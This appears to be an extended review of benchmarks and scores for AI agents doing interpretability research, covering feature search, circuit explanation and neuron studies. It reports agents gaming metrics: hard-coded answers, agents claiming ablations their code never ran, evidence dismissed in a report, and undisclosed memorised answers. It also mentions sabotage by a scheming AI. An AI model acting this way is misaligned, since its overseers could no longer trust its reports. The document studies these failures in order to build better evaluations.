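| Claude's SAE may fit one artificial model | Only with different artificial models | No | Partly, by varying the artificial data |
| SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below trained ones | No | No | Yes, by submitting the perfect dictionary |
| Claude rejected an idea after a bug | No | No | No |

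Held-out data is the easiest protection to add and stops the crudest cheating, but it has to differ from the development data in the respect that matters. Some automated research systems now separate the two. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes software in which an AI judge checks, before the search begins, that the score used during the search and the final score are independent and use different data. This would have stopped Codex's hard-coded answers from counting in the final result. If both scores used SCR, though, both could be higher for the wrong dictionary.

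Version numbers help readers keep old and new results separate, but they can't show that a newly published result is misleading. In December 2024, Karvonen and colleagues reported that a simple type of SAE showed less feature absorption than others. After they improved its training, it showed the most, and they concluded that many entries in the earlier SAEs had probably never fired. SAEBench keeps the old and new results as separate releases so that readers don't mix them by accident.

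Trying to break a metric catches the most problems, and researchers can sometimes do it with simple submissions whose correct ranking is known in advance, such as Chanin's perfect dictionary and the frozen SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues recommend. They could run such checks before they give an agent the metric. For labels, they could submit some that are deliberately too broad, too narrow or random, and confirm that the score ranks them all below a correct one.

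One commenter on Chanin's post suggested having a second Claude search for artificial data on which the new SAEs fail. An SAE that survived this search would be a much better candidate for tests on real language models. Those tests would still be the weak point, because even the most reliable score in Chanin's audit was poor at separating variants of the same design.

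## Scores for finding features and explaining circuits

A label score measures how well one sentence describes a feature that somebody has already picked out. An investigator also has to choose what to test, read the results and decide when the evidence is good enough. In newer benchmarks, agents must do this work before submitting an answer.

An early example is FIND, which Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues released in 2023. They wrote functions that imitate parts of a neural network, each with a known description, and let an agent investigate them by choosing inputs and looking at the outputs. The agent formed hypotheses and revised them as results came in, but its descriptions tended to capture a function's overall behaviour and miss local details. For example, an agent might report that a function doubles its input without noticing that it returns zero for inputs between 3 and 5. Because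 the functions only imitated parts of a network, the results could not show how well agents investigate a real one.

### One feature among 131,072

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find the one feature in a published dictionary that best represents a named concept, such as cats, tax filing or the Portuguese language. The dictionaries come from Gemma Scope, and each has 131,072 features for one layer of Gemma 2. The 20 tasks are spread over two layers.

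An agent can send up to 64 texts of its own at a time. A program then either lists the features that fire most strongly on each text or measures features the agent asks about. It reports each feature's activation and its rank in the whole dictionary. The agent has an hour and no internet access, and at the end it submits the number of one feature.

The researchers test that feature on texts the agent has never seen. Eight express the concept, eight are easy to confuse with it, and four are unrelated. For Portuguese, one of the confusing texts is an English sentence about Portuguese grammar. Each task also has a reference feature, which the researchers call the expert's answer. The reference feature for cats comes from Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, and the researchers chose most of the others by searching and checking candidates themselves.

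The submitted feature gets three scores, and the overall score is their average:

Rank = 100 × 2r_ref / (r_f + r_ref)

Selectivity = 100 × max(0, 2 × AUROC − 1)

Steering = 100 × max(0, (T_f − max(T_base, T_random)) / 4)

In the rank score, r_f is the submitted feature's average position when a program sorts the whole dictionary by activation on the eight texts that express the concept. r_ref is the same average for the reference feature. A feature as prominent as the reference scores 100, and a more prominent one scores higher.

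AUROC is the probability that a feature fires more strongly on a random text that expresses the concept than on a random text that does not, with ties counting as half. A feature that fires at random has an AUROC of 0.5 and a selectivity of 0.

For the steering score, a program steers Gemma with the feature while it answers 20 ordinary requests, such as "Explain gravity to a ten-year-old". OpenAI's GPT-4o rates from 0 to 4 how strongly the concept appears in each answer, and T_f is the average rating. T_base is the average rating without steering, and T_random is the average when the program steers with a random direction of the same length.

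### Ten agents against the reference

Each agent attempted every task three times. The table shows average scores.

| Agent | Overall | Rank | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference features | 85.56 | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.41 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.04 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.93 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 |
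| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.57 | 70.25 | 90.90 | 26.55 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.57 | 69.49 | 86.78 | 22.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.28 | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.34 | 55.63 | 84.19 | 23.19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.27 | 47.66 | 84.85 | 24.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.27 | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 |

The top three agents' scores are too close to separate, since Kimi K3's overall score varied by about two points from run to run. The best agents nearly matched the reference features on selectivity but scored only about half as high on steering. Kimi K3 scored roughly 20 points below the reference features overall, losing about nine points on steering, about nine on rank and two on selectivity.

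Tan and colleagues conclude that agents lag in finding features that control the model's behaviour. But the agents could not steer Gemma during the search because the interface shows only activations, so a third of the overall score depends on something they could not test. Better judgement might still have closed part of the gap, since the researchers describe choosing most of the reference features from activations. The results do not show how well agents would choose features if they could try steering.

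More searching did not lead to better answers. Kimi K3 wrote an average of 39 texts per task and tested 32 features, while Claude Opus 5 wrote 78 texts, tested 80 features and got almost the same overall score. The agents were also inconsistent. An agent's three attempts at a task all ended with the same feature on only 20% to 55% of the tasks, depending on the agent. Taking Grok 4.6's best attempt at each task would have raised its steering score from 31 to 46.

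Some agents designed good tests. On the cat task, Claude Opus 5 found a feature that fired strongly on sentences about cats. Claude then tested it on texts about a "copycat killer" and a "catalytic converter". The feature fired on those too, so Claude concluded that it detected the letters "cat" and rejected it. Other agents misread their results. GLM-5.2 was looking for a feature that detected descriptions of clinical symptoms, and it tested its chosen feature on a patient history that mentioned no symptoms. The feature fired strongly, but GLM-5.2 dismissed this as negligible in its report.

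### The search for Portuguese

GPT-5.6 Sol began the Portuguese task by asking for the 80 strongest features on each of eight Portuguese passages. None of the eight lists included the feature it eventually submitted. The model then asked for the 500 strongest features and added translations and texts about Portuguese. Later it compared three candidate features on six texts of its own.

| Text | Reference feature | Feature that Luna submitted | Feature that Sol submitted |
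|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese passage about Sunday mornings | 20.96 | 33.83 | 7.04 |
| Portuguese request for a restaurant table | 26.81 | 0.00 | 6.62 |
| English text about the Portuguese language | 33.67 | 3.38 | 0.00 |
| Spanish translation of the Sunday passage | 0.00 | 7.02 | 0.00 |
| Galician translation of the Sunday passage | 8.62 | 28.92 | 4.19 |
| List of Portuguese words | 23.08 | 0.00 | 5.04 |

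Luna's feature did not fire on the restaurant request. The reference feature fired on both Portuguese passages, but more strongly on an English text about Portuguese. Sol's feature was weaker but did not fire on the English and Spanish texts. When Sol extended a one-word thank-you into a long sentence, the activation rose from 1.01 to 8.48, which suggested that the feature responds more to connected Portuguese than to single words.

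On the evaluation texts, Sol's feature scored 100 for selectivity. It also steered Gemma into Portuguese slightly better than the reference feature (88.75 against 85). When asked for a four-line poem, Gemma wrote four lines of Portuguese with Sol's feature and six with the reference feature. But Sol's feature had an average position of 643 in the dictionary, compared with 13 for the reference feature, so its rank score was 100 × 26 / (642.6 + 13) ≈ 4. Position 643 is in the top half of one percent of the dictionary, but a rank score of 50 requires position 39. Sol's overall score was 64.

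Kimi K3 submitted the reference feature and scored 95. Its tests included English and Spanish translations, and an English text about Portugal's beaches, wine and history. The reference feature barely fired on these, so the tests did not reveal the weakness Sol had found.

The evaluation texts barely revealed it either. The reference feature's lowest activation on a Portuguese sentence was 14.4, and its highest on any other text was 13.0. If the researchers had included Sol's English text, which activated the feature more strongly than any Portuguese evaluation sentence did, the feature's selectivity would have fallen from 100 to about 85. The agent with the more revealing test got the lower score in this case.

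The scores did catch a worse mistake by Claude Opus 5. In Claude's own test, the feature it chose activated at 3.81 on a Portuguese passage and 4.50 on the English translation. Claude submitted the feature anyway and scored 14.

### What the score takes for granted

The reference features' selectivity of 98.92 is not surprising, because the researchers had already used the evaluation texts to check them. Scoring against a single reference can also make other good features look worse than they are. Claude Opus 5 submitted the reference feature in 25 of its 60 searches, and in another 27 it tested the reference feature but preferred a different one. Some of those 27 choices were probably mistakes, but the rank score cannot distinguish a mistake from a reasonable disagreement.

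In some tasks the reference feature was not the best one available. For property listings it scored 39 on steering, while two features that agents chose scored 90 and 94. However, Gemma's answers broke down into repetition or nonsense 33% of the time with one of these two features and 53% with the other. The steering score doesn't account for broken answers, which the researchers report separately. They limited breakdowns when they set the steering strength, but checked only five prompts.

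The score also counts any appearance of the concept as success, even if the response is strange. With GLM-5.2's feature for clinical symptoms, Gemma was asked to introduce itself and claimed to be a 32-year-old man with high blood pressure and diabetes. Only GPT-4o judged these answers, and Tan and colleagues suggest adding human checks and several judges in future versions.

### Published explanations as answer keys

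Circuits are harder to score than single features because an explanation has to say what several components do. One way to score them is to give an agent a circuit that people have already explained and check whether the agent reaches the same conclusions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tried this with six published analyses, including two of how language models complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

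Their agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, received the list of components in each circuit and 20 example prompts. It could use patching, look up which tokens an attention head draws on (a head is one of several parallel units that make up a layer's attention), and translate intermediate activations into predicted words. It also wrote new prompts to test its guesses. It averaged about 14 tool calls per component, and at the end Claude grouped the components by function.

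OpenAI's GPT-5 then matched each of the agent's explanations to one of the descriptions in the original paper, and a match to the right description counted as correct. The circuits had only two to seven groups, so even a vague explanation had a fair chance of being matched to the right one.

The agent did fairly well by this measure, but a simpler system that received one fixed batch of experimental results and explained them in a single pass did about as well. Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to distrust the agreement.

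The published answers may be wrong or incomplete. One paper called an attention head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. When the researchers checked 150 texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. An agent that reported this accurately could lose marks for disagreeing with the paper.

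The comparison also scored only the final explanations, not how each system reached them. The two systems therefore received similar scores, even though the agent tested whether its explanations held for new kinds of sentences and the single-pass system could not run further experiments.

Claude had probably read some of the answers, too. When the researchers asked it about the Mary and John circuit without giving any data, it listed specific heads and their functions. The signs of memorisation were easy to miss during the experiment because Claude did not mention that it recognised the task, usually avoided the paper's terms, and still made mistakes. GPT-5, the judge, also remembered the circuit. For another circuit, Claude could guess a plausible mechanism from the task alone.

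To see how much the systems relied on memory, the researchers mixed the experimental results with shuffled versions of the same results:

noisy result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Claude's accuracy barely changed at moderate noise but fell sharply once the noise level α exceeded 0.7. If Claude had relied only on memory, its accuracy should have stayed the same at every noise level, so the systems were using the experimental results to some extent. The stable accuracy at moderate noise could mean that Claude remembered the answer or that it recognised the real pattern through the noise.

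### Swapping heads instead of comparing answers

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, a researcher should be able to replace one head's weights with the other's and see little change in the model's predictions. The researchers swap the weights that determine where a head looks (KQ) separately from those that determine what it passes on (OV). The distance between two heads is

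distance = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the model's predictions change after each swap. It is zero when they stay the same.

They use these distances to judge whether an agent has grouped the heads sensibly. For each head, let a be its average distance to the others in its group, and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The silhouette score is

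s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a is 0.1 and b is 0.4, the score is 0.75. If the agent puts the same head in the wrong group, so that a is 0.4 and b is 0.1, the score is −0.75. The table shows the average over all heads for the five circuits the researchers tested this way.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups | Single-pass system's groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
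| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups always scored higher than random ones, which suggests that the test detects something real. But they scored only 0.02 for coloured objects, so either the published grouping or the test is poor there. Runs with higher silhouette scores tended to agree more with the published groups, except on the Pythia circuit, where there was almost no relationship.

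The test could help researchers pick the best of several runs, since the agents' results varied a lot. But it would be a weak target for optimisation, because an agent could run a standard clustering program on the distances it measures and find good groups without explaining what any head does. The test covers only attention heads, and Haklay and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

### Circuits with known workings

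Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoid disputed and memorised answers by using networks whose workings are already known. Other researchers had made these networks by compiling short programs into the weights of small networks, then using further training to produce more natural-looking networks in which the corresponding components do the same jobs. The benchmark has 84 networks with 163 components in total. The team left out two versions of the Mary and John task because agents might remember them.

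One program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x, so the input c, x, a gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. In the trained network, an MLP in the first layer detects each x, and an attention head in the second layer averages the results.

The agent receives the circuit and five examples of inputs and outputs, but not the program. It describes each component and chooses one of five tags for it, such as "indicator" for a component that detects a property. Then it describes what the whole network does. The researchers' agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and designs an intervention to test it. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE proposes another, up to three in total.

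For the MLP that detects x, HyVE running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 found that the MLP's output for x differed sharply from its output for other letters. HyVE guessed that the MLP was an x detector and tested this by patching in the activations from another letter. The network responded almost exactly as if the letter itself had changed.

A program scores the tags, and two language models judge the descriptions. The researchers use the lower of the two judges' scores because they consider it worse to reward a false claim than to penalise an incomplete one. The table also shows how often the agent's code ran without errors.

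| Model running HyVE | Correct tags | Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | Correct account of the whole network | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The tag scores look better than they are. Three of the tags apply only to MLPs and the other two only to attention heads. An agent that gave every MLP the most common MLP tag, and every head the most common head tag, would be right for 104 of the 163 components (64%). Qwen barely beat this, and the best model was only 15 percentage points above it. The quality of the descriptions separates the models more clearly.

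An agent can also get a high score for the whole network after hardly examining it. The researchers ran Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, on 31 of the networks with the same Claude model and no prescribed steps. It matched HyVE's accuracy of about 77% on this measure, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 cases it only observed the network, and in the other 4 it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. HyVE did better on the tags and component descriptions.

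Khan and colleagues also tested HyVE on a more realistic case, using ten components of Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model from Meta. Previous work had linked these components to adding three numbers. They included some that looked important but had little effect on the answer. The researchers worked out the reference roles with their own experiments, and three people judged the descriptions.

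| Model running HyVE | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini's descriptions were the best on the artificial networks but by far the worst on this circuit. It often assumed that a component caused the answer because the component's activations indicated the answer. One circuit with ten components is too little evidence to rank the models, but the reversal suggests that high scores on small artificial networks may not carry over to real ones.

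Claude handled one of the misleading components well. It first guessed that one head carried the third number to the end of the sentence, but removing the head did not reduce accuracy. Claude then proposed that the head was a backup, and found that removing it mattered once two other heads were also removed. An agent that stopped after one test would have missed the head's role. The commenter on Gao's essay raised this problem of compensating components.

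### Scoring the experiments

Khan and colleagues also scored the steps before the final answer. On a sample of 17 components, the three strongest models' hypotheses almost always followed from their observations. The experiments they planned to test those hypotheses were weaker. Scored from 0 to 2 on whether they would really test the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's plans averaged 1.71, Gemini's 1.41 and Claude's 1.24. But GPT-5.4's code failed so often that many of its good plans produced no evidence. Its lower final scores are therefore partly due to coding failures, and better software tools might raise them even if its reasoning didn't improve.

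One agent received partial credit for a plan to disable the head that averages over earlier tokens and see whether the network stopped computing the fraction correctly. This would show that the head matters, but not whether it attends to all earlier tokens equally or mainly to the x's. One agent got this wrong and described the head as attending mainly to the x's.

People struggle to agree on the quality of such plans. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In their larger sample, two human raters reached 0.96 on accounts of the whole network and 0.80 on descriptions of components, but only 0.46 on experimental plans. They therefore left plan quality out of the benchmark's official scores.

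Existing scores are most reliable at the end of an investigation, when an agent has submitted a feature or a description and the right answer is known. They don't measure how well an agent chooses a question, because researchers supply the concept or circuit. They also give little direct credit for good experiments, although removing HyVE's testing stage lowered its accuracy on whole networks by 1 to 14 points, depending on the model.

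A program could check some of the missing steps. It could record whether an agent intervened on the network, or compare the submitted answer with the agent's own data. The second check would have flagged Claude's Portuguese feature, which fired more strongly on English. Scoring whether an agent chose the right tests is much harder. Sol's test with English text about Portuguese was valuable because it challenged an explanation that had passed easier tests, but a program could detect this only if someone had already thought of that weakness.

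## Work that has no agreed score

Benchmarks for features and circuits work because researchers have already picked the concept or circuit and believe they know the answer. Much interpretability research happens earlier, when nobody can yet say what a right answer would look like. Hobbhahn, Carlsmith and others have ranked kinds of research by how easily AI could take them over, and their rankings help explain why some of this work is hard to score.

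### Ranking research by ease of automation

Hobbhahn's *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* ranks interpretability projects by difficulty. Small variations within a method, such as trying several activation functions in an SAE, are the easiest because the main obstacle is running the experiments. Improving one part of a method is harder. For example, an agent might invent a new way to label SAE features and then have to compare it rigorously with the old one. The hardest projects develop entirely new paradigms, such as APD, which splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. Hobbhahn expects this work to be significantly harder to automate than the typical project that makes AI more capable, because it needs both theoretical insight and competent execution, and its goal is so vague.

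The order partly reflects how much existing scoring an agent can reuse. Someone who changes an activation function can run SAEBench unchanged, and someone who invents a labelling method can still test how well the labels predict activations. APD does not produce a dictionary of activation directions, so its inventors could not simply run the same tests and compare scores.

Carlsmith sorts research by how people check the results. In "number-go-up" research, a clear quantity improves or it doesn't. In normal science, experiments give feedback, but people have to interpret it. In conceptual research, people mostly think about whether an argument is right, which he considers a comparatively weak form of evaluation. Chanin's attempt to raise F1 on artificial data is in the first category, finding out whether an attention head is a backup is in the second, and defining what a feature is falls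 in the third. Anthropic's work on agents that train models to be less deceptive comes close to the first category, since public benchmarks could measure success.

Poor evaluation slows automation even if the AI is capable and isn't trying to mislead anyone. If developers can't tell which attempts are better, they can't train a model to produce better work or improve its work by trial and error. Carlsmith adds that people usually judge the process behind a result as well as the result. For example, a reader who can't check a string theory textbook can still ask who wrote it. Researchers often have good evidence that a colleague was trying to get the right answer, but they have less evidence of this kind about an AI. They therefore have to rely more on the work itself, and they already disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

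These considerations are scored in the January 2026 forecast that AI will speed up most capabilities research before safety research. Its author rated ten areas of AI research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, combined those ratings with three chatbots' ratings, and took a weighted average. Higher numbers mean AI should speed up the area more easily. The table compares interpretability with research on making training and running models cheaper.

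| Factor | Weight | Interpretability | Training efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 7.62 | 6.12 |
| Routine engineering more than new insight | 1.5 | 4.56 | 6.23 |
| Plenty of existing papers and code | 0.2 | 4.88 | 7.00 |
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.88 | 9.12 |
| Limited by labour more than by computing power | 2.5 | 7.88 | 5.25 |
| Little risk of sabotage by a scheming AI | 0.4 | 2.00 | 9.00 |
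| Companies have a reason to automate it | 0.5 | 3.88 | 9.12 |
| Weighted average | | 5.53 | 7.09 |

Interpretability's average is 1.56 points below the 6.45 average for the five areas of capabilities research, and feedback accounts for 1.52 of those points. The other six factors almost cancel out, because interpretability has shorter tasks and depends less on computing power. If its feedback rating rose from 3.88 to 7.5, its average would rise to about 6.6, slightly above the average for capabilities research. This supports the case for building metrics now.

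The ratings are guesses, and the author warns that the result is sensitive to the weights. A single number for the whole field also hides the spread that Hobbhahn describes. The same forecast gives alignment theory 1.38 for feedback and 1.50 for how routine the work is. Inventing a new interpretability paradigm is probably more like alignment theory than like labelling features.

### Choosing what to explain

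Suppose a team has a year of agent labour and wants to know whether a model is deceptive. It could look for the parts of the network involved in deception, or it could first explain as much of the network as possible and then look for deception.

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability startup Goodfire, formerly at OpenAI, defends a version of the second approach in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026). He compares a network to a jigsaw or a crossword, where each piece filled in narrows down the pieces around it, so explaining the whole network may be easier than explaining only the parts that people care about. The blog thezvi quotes a passage in which he accepts "deception" as a useful initial frame, but expects the components behind deceptive behaviour to have a finer structure that matters for alignment and that nobody will know about without looking.

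One of his examples is a neuron that tracks the righteousness someone feels when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative. He says that neurons for feelings and social cues like this are among the most common he and his colleagues have found. An agent given a list of concepts to find, as in SAEScientist-Bench, would not look for this feeling, because nobody would think to list it.

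Google DeepMind's interpretability team takes a pragmatic approach that starts from specific safety problems, so people learn early whether the work is useful. A team that set out to map a network could spend a year on it and then find that the map doesn't help with deception.

Each strategy has an obvious score, but researchers can't use these scores to choose between strategies. A team that starts from deception can measure the accuracy of its detector, and a team that maps the network can count the neurons it has explained. Each score assumes that the team chose the right strategy. The outcome that matters is whether developers end up with safer models, which takes years to observe and depends on many other things.

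Researchers could get some earlier evidence by planting deceptive behaviour in a model and giving both teams the same amount of compute to find it. But researchers already know how to describe a behaviour they planted, so the test favours the team that starts from a named concept. The mapping team's main argument is that the important mechanisms may not match any concept that people would name in advance.

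### Inventing a new way to divide a network

Researchers divide the same network in different ways, into neurons, SAE features or weight components. They have changed their minds about the right division more than once, and the case of one neuron shows why an agent following a score might not have changed its mind.

The neuron is in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years researchers cited it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Cammarata writes that he had seen its grid of images hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds wondering what single thing they might have in common and noticed a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes move its activation in the opposite direction.

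A label such as "cat faces and car fronts" would have predicted many of the neuron's strongest activations. An agent rewarded for predicting activations would have had little reason to abandon that label unless the test images had included flames or foxes. Cammarata improved on it by asking a different question about data that everyone already had.

He thinks most apparent mixtures arise in a similar way. As a network trains, a neuron starts to detect patterns related to those it already detects, a process he calls recursive generalization. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". If this is typical, researchers can study neurons directly, without first using an SAE to untangle them.

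Cammarata also says that the superposition hypothesis rested on little evidence. The circuit that he and Chris Olah used to introduce it was the only one of its kind they ever showed, and he knows of no second published example. But the field had other reasons for moving away from neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026) list three in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*: neurons fire on unrelated inputs, the way a network represents a concept seems to change from layer to layer, and single facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Their experiments, done in Anthropic's fellowship programme, weaken all three objections.

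Researchers who agree on studying neurons can still divide up a neuron's work differently. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, traces which components activate a neuron and which ones use its output, then groups the neuron's firings into "modes" according to the job it does. Shone and Dunlap look at what a neuron adds to the model's output. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron fires on prompts about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the word "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. An automated description of the neuron's inputs didn't mention John.

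A good division should also have only a few units that matter at a time. Tigges and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP blocks for each token. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest only 21.5%, but the largest has so many more neurons that it had to keep about twenty times as many. Larger models therefore look simpler by share, but an agent explaining one prediction has more neurons to read.

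Changing the network can also raise a score. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes a new activation function that raised the share of neurons with a quickly recognisable meaning from 35% to 60% without hurting the model's performance. However, the change may have made some features that were already hard to interpret even harder to find. Someone who maximised the share of clear neurons would have counted it as a complete success.

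Researchers could use surprise accounting to compare all these divisions in the same units if they agreed on what to count as unsurprising in a large language model. Even then, AI agents might struggle to invent a better division. In Owen and Bye's test, agents struggled to invent a training technique even though success was easy to measure.

### Deciding that an explanation is complete

Cammarata's essay attracted attention mainly for its numbers. In 2023 he started a project at OpenAI that had GPT-4 write explanations of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that, for the project's best-known result, a short explanation had to account for more than half of the variance in a neuron's activations. Only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons (1.7%) passed. According to the Hindustan Times, Cammarata has now used modern AI tools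 to examine a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model, and estimates that about 70% have just one main meaning.

The tools and the criterion changed while the network stayed the same, and the two figures don't show how much each change contributed to the difference. Sampling error is too small to explain it, since a share of 70% in a sample of 500 is accurate to within about 4 percentage points. Researchers could separate the two effects by applying the 2023 criterion to the new descriptions of the same 500 neurons. If 60% passed, most of the gain would come from better explanations, whereas a pass rate of 5% would mean it came mainly from a looser standard for what counts as understanding.

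The share of neurons that people count as understood varies widely across studies.

| What counts as success | Neurons examined | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A short explanation by GPT-4 accounts for over half the variance | All neurons in GPT-2 XL | 1.7% |
| A person can quickly find a clear hypothesis | Models in the SoLU study, before the change | 35% |
| One main meaning | 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL | about 70% |
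| One main job, often with related offshoots | A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B | about 90% |
| Not an arbitrary mixture, judging by strong activations | Small sets that Cammarata examined closely | about 97% |

The models also differ, so only the two GPT-2 XL rows are directly comparable. The Qwen figure also counts poles instead of neurons. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that means one thing when positive and another when negative counts as two clean poles. About 7% more of the poles have two related functions, and Cammarata's team does not yet understand about 2–4%. The blogger thezvi considers the essay good work but warns that going from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like improvement.

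Cammarata himself says the figure depends on where people set the threshold for weak activations and what they count as "one thing". He describes a neuron for the Titanic that also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it fires on ten texts: four about the Titanic at strength 10, four about other voyages at strength 3, and two about steam engines at strength 2.

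| Rule for judging the neuron | Share that fits one meaning |
|---|---|
| Count all ten texts, with "the Titanic" as the meaning | 40% |
| Weight each text by the strength of the activation | 71% |
| Count only activations above 5 | 100% |
| Count all ten texts, with "ships and steam travel" as the meaning | 100% |

A researcher who requires 90% would call this neuron understood under only two of the four rules. Cammarata doesn't think much depends on the exact number, and added one only because early readers of the essay felt lost without it. He also warns against optimising the number. An agent told to raise the share could do so by ignoring weak activations or choosing broader meanings, without learning anything about the network.

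According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, still sees several meanings in some of its examples, and called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The Hindustan Times reports that he also worries it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture even if people can make sense of some of what each neuron does. In his deliberately absurd example, the neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

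The example shows why neuron-by-neuron scores cannot establish whether an explanation of a network is complete. Both neurons could be described perfectly without either description revealing the plan. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, not counting larger groups. Cammarata could answer that most pairs never interact, and that a good map would show the ones that do. That would make the search manageable, but researchers would still have to show that they had not missed a rare connection.

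Very different estimates of the field's progress may therefore be compatible. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Jacob Hilton of ARC puts researchers' understanding of the inner workings of top models at less than 0.01%. Hilton's figure covers the whole model, while Cammarata's 90% is the share of poles for which somebody can name a main function. Similarly, a person might know the main meaning of most words in a foreign language and still not be able to follow a conversation.

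Tigges and colleagues had agents write descriptions of neurons, then tested what another model could do with them, which is stricter than asking whether a description sounds right. The model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison was with random text, and the vague label "stop" also got full marks in that kind of comparison. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have undone.

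Whether 73% is enough depends on the use. It may satisfy a developer who wants to know why a model gave one wrong answer, but a developer who wants to rule out hidden behaviour cares about the cases the description misses. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. A description that left out the tornadoes might score almost as well on average over ordinary text. They also concede that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

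Shone and Dunlap's result also depends on definitions. They find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The figure is low, but it covers only what a neuron adds on a single occasion. A neuron could add one concept on one occasion and an unrelated one on another without raising it.

### Checking another agent's research

If agents choose their own questions and invent their own methods, someone has to decide which of their papers to believe. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about unfinished work, Chenhao Tan (2025) calls interpretability a "dream problem" for research agents. The experiments need only a model and some computing power, and a researcher can test a claim about a component by removing it. Tan thinks that by 2025 the bottleneck had already moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing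 and trusting their output.

His team's answer is another agent, MechEvalAgent. The research agent has to hand over its plan, its code and its findings, and MechEvalAgent judges them on three dimensions:

- coherence, which is whether the code does what the plan proposed;
- reproducibility, which is whether another agent can rerun or rewrite the code and get the same findings;
- generalizability, which is whether the finding holds in new situations designed for the purpose.

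Coherence checks have already exposed serious failures. Some agents claimed to have run ablations, experiments that remove a component to see what changes, when their code contained none. Others reported a causal test but had used a check that could not show causation. In a task like the Mary and John circuit, one agent's "validation" only looked up whether a component was on the list of components it had started with, so it would have passed even if the list was wrong.

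These failures are worse than ordinary mistakes because a reader of the finished report could not detect them. In the earlier benchmarks, an agent submitted a feature or a description and a program compared it with an answer. Here no answer exists, so the reader relies on the agent's account of its experiments, which may be false. As Haklay and colleagues found with published circuits, a score for the final explanation can also fail to show whether an agent tested it at all.

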